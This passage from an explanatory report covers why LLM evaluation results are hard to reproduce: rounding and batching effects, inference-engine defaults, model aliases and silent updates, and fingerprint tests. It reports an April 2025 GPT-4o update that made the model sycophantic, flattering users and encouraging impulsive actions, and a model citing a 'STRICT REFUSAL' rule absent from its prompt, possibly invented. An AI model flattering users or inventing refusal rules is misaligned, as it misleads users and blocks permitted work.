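| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 points | 5.7 points | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 points | 6.0 points | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 1.3 points | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning before answering, which gives small differences more chances to grow. Their top two candidate tokens are also often nearly tied. The first model's answers also varied in length, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in bfloat16.

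AIME'24 has 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. Marking each problem right or wrong by a coin toss would give a standard deviation of 9.1 points, about the same as the largest value in the table. On MATH500, a much longer test, no model's standard deviation exceeded 1.6 points. The study's well-known "9 percent" therefore describes a reasoning model on a very short test, and a typical benchmark score would vary much less.

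Individual answers changed far more often than you would guess from the MATH500 scores. In bfloat16, over 90 percent of the DeepSeek-Qwen model's answers differed in at least one place between configurations, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. Most of the differences evidently cancelled out or didn't affect the final result. The probability of the top token tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones.

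Running everything in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged.

### Differences between inference engines

An *inference engine* is a program that loads a model's weights and generates text from them. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested five engines on five open models and four benchmarks, and compared them with Hugging Face's transformers library. They used the same weights, FP16 precision, prompts, requested decoding settings and GPU throughout. They used greedy decoding, sent one request at a time to avoid batch effects, and repeated each test with twelve random seeds.

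DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had the widest spread, 16.6 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. GPQA is a harder science test.

| Engine | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| transformers | 78.5 percent | 33.3 percent |
| vLLM | 78.3 percent | 33.8 percent |
| SGLang | 78.2 percent | 31.3 percent |
| llama.cpp | 78.2 percent | 31.8 percent |
| LMDeploy | 73.5 percent | 35.9 percent |
| Ollama | 61.9 percent | 27.3 percent |

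Each of these scores was the same with all twelve seeds, so an evaluator who had used only Ollama would have seen a stable 61.9 percent and had no reason to doubt it.

The largest differences came from settings. Ollama adds a beginning-of-text marker even when the user has prepared the full prompt, and LMDeploy does the same for this DeepSeek model. Ollama also applies a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. The penalty probably hurts mathematical reasoning because a worked solution has to repeat numbers and phrases. Pape and colleagues corrected each setting separately and measured the gain on GSM8K.

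| Model and engine | Original gap to transformers | Gain from removing the extra marker | Gain from removing the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen on Ollama | 16.6 points | 7.4 points | 11.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B on Ollama | 9.9 points | 8.3 points | 1.7 points |
| DeepSeek-Qwen on LMDeploy | 4.9 points | 4.7 points | Not applicable |

The corrections account for nearly all of the gap in the last two rows. For DeepSeek-Qwen on Ollama, the two gains add up to more than the gap, so they probably overlap. The 16.6 points come mostly from a different prompt and a different rule for choosing tokens, which a careful user could have fixed.

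Other differences remain after such corrections. Most of the engines save work by caching the beginning of a prompt, which changes how they group later sums. Turning the cache off raised DeepSeek-Qwen's GPQA score by 3.5 points on Ollama (a net change of seven of the 198 questions) and lowered it by 0.5 on llama.cpp (a net change of one). When two tokens had the same logit, LMDeploy chose between them according to which parallel thread finished first. Making it break ties as transformers does lowered the same model's score by 3.5 points. None of the numerical optimisations consistently raised or lowered scores.

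Differences of this size can reverse a comparison between similar models. On GPQA, Qwen3-4B beat DeepSeek-Qwen 35.9 to 33.3 percent with transformers but lost 35.4 to 35.9 percent with LMDeploy. The ranking of the models matched the ranking with transformers in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. In a safety test, the share of adversarial prompts that succeeded against DeepSeek-Qwen varied by 8.9 points between engines.

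Total scores understate how often the outputs change. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-Qwen's final answers under Ollama and transformers differed on 27 percent of the questions, although the scores differed by only 16.6 points. Two engines could have equal scores and fail on different questions.

Readers often can't tell which engine produced a published result. Pape and colleagues used a language model to find 9,018 recent conference papers whose authors had run open models themselves. Of these papers, 2,257 had no code, and 36 percent of those named the engine.

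### Hosted models set to be deterministic

Commercial services give their users even less control. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five hosted models ten times on each of eight tasks, with settings that should have made the output deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15 percent between runs, and no model gave consistent outputs on every task.

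They also report a gap of up to 70 percent between the best and worst possible performance. The best score presumably counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs answered it correctly, and the worst only if every run did. Total scores can stay stable across runs even when many individual answers change. Suppose 15 percent of questions are always right, 15 percent are always wrong and the rest are right half the time. Every run would score about 50 percent, but the best possible score would be close to 85 percent and the worst close to 15.

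Atıl and colleagues propose measuring stability directly with the *total agreement rate*, the share of questions on which all runs agree. One version requires the whole output to match, and the other requires only the extracted answer to match. The two rates can differ widely, because the wording of an explanation might vary between runs while the answer stays the same.

The researchers couldn't determine what caused the variation because they had no access to the servers. They suspect it arises because the services process several users' requests together. In an earlier version of the paper, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), they report that industry insiders gave a similar explanation and that this sharing may be essential for using the hardware efficiently. The explanation fits the later experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, although a provider could also have changed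 a model between runs.

### What repeated runs average out

Evaluators often deal with variation by running a test several times and reporting the average. How much this helps depends on the cause.

| Cause | Example | Effect of repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling randomness | A verbalizer draws different words at temperature 1 | Averages out |
| Numerical differences that vary between runs | A busy server uses larger batches | Averages out, if the runs cover the usual range of conditions |
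| Numerical differences that stay fixed | The same GPU and batch size add in the same order every time | Remains until the evaluator changes the configuration |
| Systematic engine differences | A default setting penalises repeated words | Remains |

Suppose an engine shifts the score by *b* points and independent runs vary around the shifted score with a standard deviation of σ. After *m* runs, the expected squared error of the average is

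b² + σ²/m

If an engine shifts the score by b = 5 points and the standard deviation between runs is σ = 2, the typical error is 5.1 points with four runs and 5.0 with 100. Averaging more runs reduces the random variation but doesn't remove the engine's shift. For this reason, Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the variation within an engine separately from the differences between engines. Their tests at temperature 0.7 showed nearly the same gaps between engines as greedy decoding.

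Yuan and colleagues also tested sampling, giving DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B either 16 or 64 attempts at each AIME'24 problem in six configurations with different batch sizes and GPU counts. In bfloat16, the standard deviation of the average scores across configurations fell from 1.7 points with 16 attempts to 0.4 with 64. They attribute this variation largely to limited precision. However, sampling randomness alone can produce a standard error of up to 2.3 points with 30 problems and 16 attempts each. With 64 attempts, the standard deviation in FP32 was 0.7, higher than in bfloat16. Numerical differences may therefore add little to the spread when the model is sampling, even though they make it impossible to repeat a run exactly from its random seed.

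### Three precisions in one explainer

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary question-answering models, but explainers run on the same software. *vLLM-Lens*, for example, is an add-on that runs activation oracles and probes inside vLLM, where batches change as requests arrive. Its developers report that it is 8 to 44 times as fast as existing alternatives on a single GPU, so researchers have a good reason to use it.

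An NLA has three places where precision can affect the result, because its target model, verbalizer and reconstructor are separate models.

The target model's numerical precision affects its activations. If the target reads a fixed text, rounding changes each activation slightly, and the verbalizer describes the changed activation. The effect can be much larger if the target also writes the text, as in a chat, because rounding can change a token, and the activations at later positions then come from a different text. To compare two precisions, researchers should therefore save the text from one run and have the target read it at both precisions.

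The verbalizer's precision affects the explanation because rounding its weights changes the probability of each word, even if the activation is identical. Explanations are usually short, which may limit how far numerical differences spread, but the probabilities can shift from the first word. Because the verbalizer samples at temperature 1, an evaluator can't attribute a difference between two explanations to precision and would have to compare many explanations of the same activations.

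The reconstructor's precision affects the score. Two reconstructors can receive the same explanation word for word and return different activations. Suppose that rounding adds an error to the reconstruction, that this error is unrelated to the error already there, and that its average squared length is *q*. The loss then rises from L to L + q, so that

new FVE = old FVE − q / E ‖h − h̄‖²

For activations of length one, an error of length 0.1 gives q = 0.01. If the denominator is 0.5, as in the earlier two-number example, the FVE falls by 0.02. Someone comparing FVE scores might conclude that the verbalizer had become worse, even though a reader would notice no change in the explanation.

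An evaluator can measure each effect separately by saving intermediate results. They can record the target's activations at both precisions, give one set of activations to both versions of the verbalizer, and score one set of explanations with both versions of the reconstructor. Changing everything at once would show only the combined effect, in which some errors might cancel out.

### Eight-bit copies of explainers

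Neuronpedia's copy of the Gemma verbalizer uses an eight-bit format called FP8. The usual version of FP8 for weights keeps three binary digits after the leading one, so rounding can change a weight by up to about 6 percent, compared with 0.4 percent in bfloat16. Many of these errors cancel out when a model adds thousands of products, but the copy is a different checkpoint from the one kitft released.

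Neuronpedia left the output head (the last matrix, which produces the logits) in its original precision because, according to the card, its numerical accuracy matters. The card describes the method as "weight-only", but the scheme it names, FP8_DYNAMIC, normally also rounds the values passing between layers while the model runs. That would add another source of error, but it is unclear from the card whether it happens here.

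The example server runs the verbalizer with SGLang and the other two models with transformers, so one explanation and its score depend on two engines. The target and the reconstructor have separate options for reduced precision. Another option truncates the target model, presumably by removing the layers after the one being read. This shouldn't change the activation, since later layers can't affect it.

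"FP8" also refers to more than one file format. A second Neuronpedia script makes eight-bit models with a different library, and this version of SGLang can't load them. The card recommends that library only for the target and the reconstructor. It gives no FVE for the eight-bit verbalizer, so users can't tell how much the conversion reduces quality. Neuronpedia also published an eight-bit copy of the NLA verbalizer for layer 53 of Llama-3.3-70B, and both copies have "FP8" in their names.

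A host can also change a model's precision without changing its name. Featherless' *kitft/nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* (2026) keeps kitft's original name, like the same host's listing for the Gemma verbalizer, and gives the precision as FP8 in a separate field. kitft's FVE of 0.752 is for the released weights paired with a particular reconstructor. If someone copied only the model name from the host into a results table, an eight-bit test would look like a test of the released weights.

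### What Neuronpedia's public service runs

Neuronpedia's public website may not use its eight-bit copy. The card's launch command shows a configuration that the software supports, but the service may run a different one. Lin and Chanin's May 2026 announcement of the public interface doesn't specify the engine or the precision.

In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) wrote on 31 August that Neuronpedia had built interp-engine to run all its production work, including NLAs, and that the engine uses vLLM by default. The eight-bit card, however, describes SGLang. The service may have switched engines after its launch, or the card may describe a set-up that the public site never used.

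Lin reports that Neuronpedia checked interp-engine's outputs for more than 50 models against transformers and other interpretability engines, and found errors in some of those engines. These checks make a large mistake in the activations less likely. He doesn't report whether explanations or FVE stayed the same, or at what precision the service runs the target, the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The name "kitft-l41" could refer to kitft's original files or the eight-bit copy.

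The public interface allows 120 requests an hour, each for up to 16 token positions, so a user can collect as many as 1,920 explanations an hour. This is enough to measure how much the explanations of one activation vary. To find out whether the service's precision or engine shifts all the explanations in the same direction, the user would need to run kitft's original weights on the same activations and compare the results.

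## Model names, version identifiers and silent changes behind them

Users select an explainer on Neuronpedia's public service by name, as they do with other hosted models. The server needs the name only to route the request, but evaluators also use it to tell readers which system they tested. The operator can change that system without changing the name.

### Identifiers and referents

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give this problem a precise form. An *identifier* is a name or code, such as "gpt-4.1". Its *referent* is the served configuration that a request under that identifier reaches, including the weights, system prompts, filters, software and hardware. A *resolution* is whatever leads from one to the other, such as a provider's routing software. In symbols, it is a mapping

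r : I → S ∪ {⊥}

where I is the set of identifiers, S is the set of possible configurations, and ⊥ means that the identifier leads nowhere, perhaps because the provider has retired the model.

The referent can depend on who sends the request, when and from where. Each such situation is an observation *c*, and the situations that matter for a given purpose form the context C. An identifier *i* has *referential stability* over C if it leads to the same configuration every time:

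stable(r, i, C) means that r(i; c) is the same for every c in C

The same model identifier can keep working on one service after it stops working on another. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, report that Cohere retired command-r-03-2024 from its own service on 15 September 2025, while AWS Bedrock went on serving it for another eleven months, until 19 August 2026.

A claim about the system called *i* is *bound* over C if *i* is stable over C and leads to a system. Otherwise it is *unbound*. An unbound claim may be true of the system that the evaluator tested, but nobody can use the identifier to get back to that system. Suppose one group reports in March that a hosted model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests, and another group measures 70 percent in June. If the March claim is bound, the gap must come from an error, a difference in method or chance. If it is unbound, the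 system may have changed and both groups may be right.

Ristea and Mavroudis therefore split every evaluation result into two assertions. The first is that some configuration had a certain property when the evaluator tested it. The second is that people who use the identifier in context C will reach that configuration. A careful evaluation supports only the first.

The definition counts an identifier as unstable only if it leads to *materially* different configurations, and what is material depends on the claim. For example, a change in the precision of an NLA's reconstructor matters to a claim about the NLA's FVE but not to one about its explanations. Outside evaluators can't see the configurations behind a hosted model, so they can't check directly whether its identifier is stable and have to rely on the provider's promises or on indirect signs.

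### What different identifiers fix

Software developers solved much of this problem for files. Git, the usual system for tracking versions of code, gives each saved state of a repository (a *commit*) an identifier computed from its contents, the *commit hash*. A *branch* is a name that moves forward with each new commit, and a *tag* is a name the owner attaches to one commit, usually to mark a release. Hugging Face, where most open explainers are published, stores models in Git repositories. A *file digest* is similar to a commit hash but identifies a single file. The table lists identifiers from weakest to strongest.

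| Identifier | Example | What it fixes | What can change behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | gpt-4o | A product line | The provider moves it to newer versions |
| A service's source name | kitft-l41 | The maker and the layer | The operator could replace the weights or software |
| Repository name | kitft/nla-gemma3-27b-L41-av | The place where the owner keeps the files | The owner can upload new files |
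| Branch | main | The newest commit in one line of work | It moves with every commit |
| Dated snapshot | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | One version, by the provider's promise | Software and hardware; users can't check the weights |
| Tag | v1.0 | One commit, by convention | The owner can move or delete it |
| Commit hash | 40 hexadecimal digits | Every file in the repository at one moment | Nothing in the files |
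| File digest | 64 hexadecimal digits | The contents of one file | Nothing in the file |

The order in the middle of the ranking is debatable. A dated snapshot may well be more stable in practice than a tag, because a large provider's customers would complain if it changed. The tag ranks higher here because anyone who recorded the commit it pointed to can check whether it has moved. Repository names and branches are about equally weak, since loading kitft's verbalizer by its repository name alone normally fetches the newest commit on the main branch.

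A commit hash identifies a version of a repository, so weights copied into a new repository get a new commit hash even though their file digests stay the same. Comparing digests would therefore show whether thejaminator's two Qwen3-8B repositories, which share an upload label, hold the same weights. Neither a commit hash nor a digest records the precision, prompt or software used to run the files.

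The source name "kitft-l41" belongs near the bottom. Lin and Chanin announced it without a commit hash, a digest or a promise that it would stay fixed, so evaluators should treat it as an alias. They invite other researchers to submit NLAs. If someone submitted a second NLA for the same layer of Gemma, "kitft-l41" would still identify kitft's, but the website's label, "Gemma 27B, Layer 41", would fit both. Neither name would distinguish kitft's current verbalizer from a retrained one.

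Hosted services can offer stronger identifiers. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each deployed version with a content hash and keeps old versions available. They write that evaluators who recorded the hash could later verify that the deployed version is bit-for-bit identical to the one they tested. Evaluators must still trust Replicate's label unless they can obtain the files and compute the hash themselves.

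### Aliases that move and names that look like aliases

DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" has worked continuously since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind it within nineteen months. A score for "deepseek-chat" could therefore belong to any of the ten, though a reader who knows the test date can probably work out the version from DeepSeek's release notes.

The same list shows that the model behind an alias can change without the change being silent. Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent if no disclosure links it to a named version and a date. By that standard, DeepSeek's updates were public, though a program sending requests to deepseek-chat would have received no warning.

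Some hosts also redirect specific names. Groq's release notes describe automatically moving requests for older Llama identifiers to newer variants. This keeps customers' programs running, but an error message would be better for evaluators because it would show that the old system was gone.

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether the model behind it can change. In a September 2025 copy of its model list, Anthropic stated that models with the same snapshot date are identical on all platforms and don't change, while names ending in "-latest" move to new snapshots. Anthropic later dropped the dates from its model names. According to its newer documentation, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a fixed snapshot, and Anthropic doesn't update the weights or configuration behind it. OpenAI still uses the short name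 as an alias. According to its *Changelog*, gpt-5.6 routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol.

All nine API providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer model names that include a version or date. Five document a way to pin an exact version, and two publish a central list of the version each alias currently points to.

### OpenAI's system fingerprint

A promise to keep a snapshot fixed would be easier to trust if every response recorded what produced it. OpenAI introduced something like this in November 2023 with the system_fingerprint field. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes the field as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings on the company's servers. The string changes when the user alters the request parameters or when OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its infrastructure,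 which it expected to do a few times a year.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field could serve as a stable reference. From 11 March to 10 May 2026, they sent requests under six OpenAI model names (two aliases and four dated snapshots). Each measurement was 100 requests with the same prompt, temperature 0 and a fixed seed, all from one account and one IP address in the United States. They collected 11,600 strings per name, or 69,600 in total.

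| Model name | Distinct strings | Share of the most common string |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2 percent |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4 percent |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4 percent |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8 percent |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2 percent |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8 percent |

Two requests drawn at random from these records would rarely carry the same string. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different strings, the chance of a match is the sum of their squares, which can't exceed the largest share:

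p₁² + p₂² + … ≤ max(p)

So the chance is at most 18.8 percent for the most stable model name and 7.2 percent for gpt-4.1. An evaluator who recorded the string with a result would usually see a different one on the next request, whether or not anything important had changed.

Updates over time can explain at most part of the variety in strings. Each name was measured 116 times, with 100 requests per measurement, and four names produced more than 116 distinct strings, so some measurements must have returned more than one. The most likely reason is that OpenAI runs many slightly different server set-ups at once and sends each request to whichever is free, though the tables don't show how much of the variety came from this and how much from updates during the two months.

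The strings still carry some information. The alias gpt-4o and the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 had 121 strings in common, and gpt-4.1 shared 156 with its April 2025 snapshot. No other pair of names shared any. Ristea and Mavroudis measured the overlap by the Jaccard similarity, the number of shared strings divided by the number found under either name:

121 / (137 + 129 − 121) = 0.83

156 / (223 + 163 − 156) = 0.68

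This fits OpenAI's documentation, which said that gpt-4o pointed to the August 2024 snapshot at the time. Someone who collected enough strings could have checked which snapshot an alias pointed to. For gpt-4.1, 67 of the alias's strings never appeared under the snapshot. Those strings may be rare, or some requests to the alias may have gone to additional servers.

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names, including the dated ones, resolves stably enough. Their data fully support the claim that system_fingerprint is unusable as a reference. The claim about the names is harder to establish, because a changed string shows only that a label changed. Under their definition, a name is unstable only if the configurations behind it differ materially, and the study compares strings rather than answers. Two strings might stand for the same weights on two types of GPU, with no effect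 on any benchmark beyond the numerical noise of a busy server. To show a material difference, a researcher would have to group the answers by string and find that they differ more between strings than across repeated runs under one string.

A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee the same behaviour either. In a 2023 demonstration by OpenAI, five requests with the same prompt, the same seed and a temperature of 0 returned four different texts, although all five responses carried the same fingerprint. OpenAI had warned of a small chance that responses could differ even then.

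Evaluators are losing even this weak signal. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the older of its two main interfaces, marks both the seed parameter and the system_fingerprint field as deprecated, and the sample response for GPT-6 Astra omits the field. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the newer Responses API, which OpenAI recommends for new projects, doesn't have the field.

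### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known early study of changes in models' answers is by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks. They found large differences on some tasks, including recognising prime numbers and writing code. Ristea and Mavroudis cite the study as evidence that providers update their systems without changing the public name.

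The change was less hidden than this suggests. OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots, which made the comparison possible. Developers who had pinned the March snapshot could keep using it for a time, while OpenAI switched the undated name "gpt-4" to the June version.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected to many readers' conclusion that GPT-4 had become less capable, arguing that a change in behaviour isn't a loss of capability. The original test of prime numbers contained only primes, so a model that switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime" would go from a very high score to a very low one, even though it had never been able to tell primes from other numbers. In the coding test, the June version often wrapped its code in formatting marks, and the researchers ran the text without removing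 them, so working code counted as a failure.

The objection is right about capability, but it doesn't help someone who needs to reproduce a score. An evaluator who ran either test on "gpt-4" in March and repeated it after the alias pointed to a different version would have got a very different result under the same model name.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an unannounced April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

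| Date | Served configuration in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | The earlier version of GPT-4o |
| 24 to 25 April | Both versions, as the new one reached more users |
| Late on 27 April | The new version with a changed system prompt |
| From 28 April | The earlier version again, after a rollback of about 24 hours |

Users saw the name GPT-4o throughout these days. Someone who tested the model on 26 April and again on 30 April would have compared two different sets of weights, and a test early on 28 April would have run on a third configuration. A test before the episode and another after it would probably give similar results, which would create the false impression that nothing had changed in between.

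OpenAI's offline tests didn't detect the problem, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A third party who repeated an ordinary benchmark might also have found no difference, because the benchmark didn't measure sycophancy.

Ristea and Mavroudis write that the update invalidated earlier evaluations of the model's persona and reasoning, but it may not have affected results for the dated snapshots that developers use, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. OpenAI's account concerns ChatGPT and doesn't mention those snapshots. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness.

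### Anthropic's infrastructure faults in 2025

A model's answers can get worse while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's serving systems that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Models | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | Worse answers |
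| Wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September at the latest | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code |
| Compiler error in the selection of tokens | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From late August; rolled back on 4 and 12 September | The most likely token sometimes dropped out |

The routing fault affected about 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4 until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change sent more traffic to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent. If a model answered 80 percent of questions correctly on the right servers and 60 percent on the wrong ones, misrouting 0.8 percent of requests would lower its score by 0.16 percentage points, too little for an ordinary evaluation to detect. Misrouting 16 percent would lower it by 3.2 points, enough to reverse a close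 comparison between two models.

These averages don't show differences between users, which arose because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one misrouted message. In a test made up of long conversations, some could therefore have run almost entirely on the wrong servers while the rest were unaffected.

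The compiler error arose from the kind of rounding that makes results differ between engines. Claude's TPU servers computed token probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler moved some steps to 32-bit precision. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025, after rewriting the code to fix the precision problem. Removing it exposed a second error in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The error also appeared or disappeared depending on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

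Anthropic replaced the fast method with an exact one. The company says this may slightly change which unlikely tokens remain available, and that in rare cases users may want to adjust their settings. The fix therefore changed the served configuration again under the same model names.

Platforms serving the same dated snapshot behaved differently, although Anthropic promised in its model list at the time that a snapshot was identical on every platform. That may have been true of the weights. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two faults didn't affect third-party platforms. Two evaluators who tested Sonnet 4 on 31 August through different platforms could have got different scores without either making a mistake.

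Evaluators also could not have known about the problem at the time. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company opened an incident only in September. It announced on 12 September that it had found the causes and published the full explanation five days later. Evaluators with dated records can now mark the affected results, but those who wrote only "Claude Sonnet 4, August 2025" can't tell how many of their requests fell in the worst days.

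### Matching published evaluations to served models

Regulators and customers use developers' detailed safety evaluations to judge the systems they can access. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) audits whether public documentation lets anyone connect the evaluated model to the served one. The audit covers thirteen providers, seven developers and six hosts. None met the full standard, a *chain of custody* from the evaluated model to the served one. The documentation did not consistently name the exact version evaluated, show an identifier for the served version in the API, and explain which changes lead to a new evaluation or limit the old one.

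The audit includes four small tests of deployed systems. They looked at:

- responses that steer a user away from an unsafe request without refusing it;
- differences between endpoints that serve DeepSeek V3;
- differences between languages within one deployment;
- answers to repeated prompts under deterministic settings over 30 days.

The tests show that behaviour can vary in each of these ways, but some of the variations are weaker evidence of silent change than others. An unaltered model can respond differently in two languages, or refuse one request and redirect another. The endpoint comparison and the 30-day test are more relevant, but different software or a busy server could produce small differences in both. The audit states that it can't attribute the variations to a particular mechanism, because no public record links the served system to an evaluated one.

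Abraham and Bucknall reached a similar result with a separate sample of nine API providers and seven hosts. Seven of the nine providers publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic names the exact snapshot it evaluated, and only in part. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards.

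OpenAI's report on GPT-5 is more typical. It gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but developers request models under names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't state which snapshot produced the scores.

None of the nine developers lets an outsider verify that the model behind an API response is the one that was evaluated. That would take something like cryptographic attestation, which no large provider offers publicly for this purpose. Eight of the nine also leave the exact model name, or snapshot name, out of their safety reports. This omission is harder to excuse, because adding the name would take almost no effort.

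One researcher scored all the providers, and a co-author checked the evidence behind the scores without rescoring the providers. The scores measure only what companies disclose, so a provider with excellent internal records but poor public ones would score badly.

The same model can also behave differently depending on the host. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so GPT-5 can refuse a prompt on Azure that it answers on OpenAI's API. Together AI states that it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while Groq doesn't disclose its precision for the same weights. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to publish such details, which suggests the others could too.

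*The name is not the model*, a LessWrong post, describes one named model accessed by two routes. On one route, about one in ten refusals cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the logged prompt. This never happened on the other route. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service may have added it, and a customer cannot tell which.

### Why providers change systems without notice

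Most of these changes have innocent explanations. Ristea and Mavroudis list maintenance, safety improvements, server capacity management and gradual releases as normal reasons to alter a system under a fixed name. A new safety filter, for example, may have to go live before anyone has time to repeat an evaluation. Providers also run trials in which different users get different versions, and they may need separate configurations for different countries.

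Keeping the name helps customers. DeepSeek kept its old names for backward compatibility, so existing programs continued to work when a new model arrived. Most customers probably prefer the better model to an identical one.

Providers don't announce some updates because they consider them too minor. OpenAI said it didn't announce the April 2025 update because it expected the effect to be "fairly subtle". It later promised to announce even subtle changes to the models in ChatGPT, and to describe their known limitations. Providers do announce other changes, but not in a way that an evaluator can use. Eight of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample keep a public changelog, but most entries concern new models and prices. Only three or four of the nine (the paper gives both numbers) describe changes in the behaviour of existing models.

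Providers also have commercial reasons not to disclose. Abraham and Bucknall expect them to resist a duty to do so, because it would raise their costs, expose them to more audits and leave them less free to adjust their systems. Anthropic said in its postmortem that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure. It also denied the suspicion users voice most often, saying it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand, time of day or server load.

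A disclosure rule would not have helped with the faults at Anthropic, at least in August 2025. The company knew it had changed its load balancing and code for choosing tokens, but it didn't know the answers had become worse. Its evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen the problem. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

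## Comparing hosted results over time and detecting a changed system

To find out whether a new hosted model is better than an old one, evaluators often test only the new model and take the old model's score from their records. If the operator has changed the old system in the meantime, part of the gap between the two scores comes from that change. Write N for the new model's score and O for the old model's. Then

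N(now) − O(then) = [N(now) − O(now)] + [O(now) − O(then)]

The first bracket is the true difference between the two systems now, and the second is the *drift* of the old endpoint.

### Anchor runs

Suppose the old model answered 62 percent of 500 questions correctly in spring, and the new model answers 66 percent correctly in autumn. The new model looks four points better. The evaluator then does an *anchor run*, repeating the old model's measurement alongside the new one, and the old model now scores 65 percent. The new model is therefore only one point ahead, and the other three points are drift.

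Use of the one-point figure is appropriate for choosing between the two endpoints today. The four-point figure measures how much better the new model is than the system people used in spring, provided the test hasn't changed. An anchor run can't show whether the endpoint or the test changed, because a new grading program or prompt template would also change the old model's score. The evaluator can check for a changed grader by running the current one on the saved answers from spring. Running a downloaded checkpoint with unchanged software in both seasons would reveal most other changes to the test.

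The differences are also uncertain, because 500 questions are only a sample. A score of p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.1 or 2.2 points for each of these scores. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 3.0 points, so a 95 percent interval extends about 6 points either way. By this calculation, the one-point lead, the three-point drift and the original four-point gap could all be due to chance.

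The calculation is too pessimistic if all the runs use the same questions, because a question that both systems get right, or both get wrong, doesn't contribute to the difference. In a *paired* comparison, only the disagreements matter. If one system alone is right on b questions and the other alone on c, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the new model alone answers 30 questions correctly and the old one alone answers 25. The lead is still one point, but its standard error falls to 1.5 points and the interval runs from −1.9 to 3.9. Suppose also that between spring and autumn the old endpoint went from wrong to right on 30 questions and from right to wrong on 15. The interval for the drift then runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points, so there is stronger evidence that the old system changed than that the new one is ahead. This comparison requires the spring answer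 to every question, not just the total. Numerical noise also changes some answers, so a second anchor run on the same day helps to show how much the score varies when nobody has changed the system.

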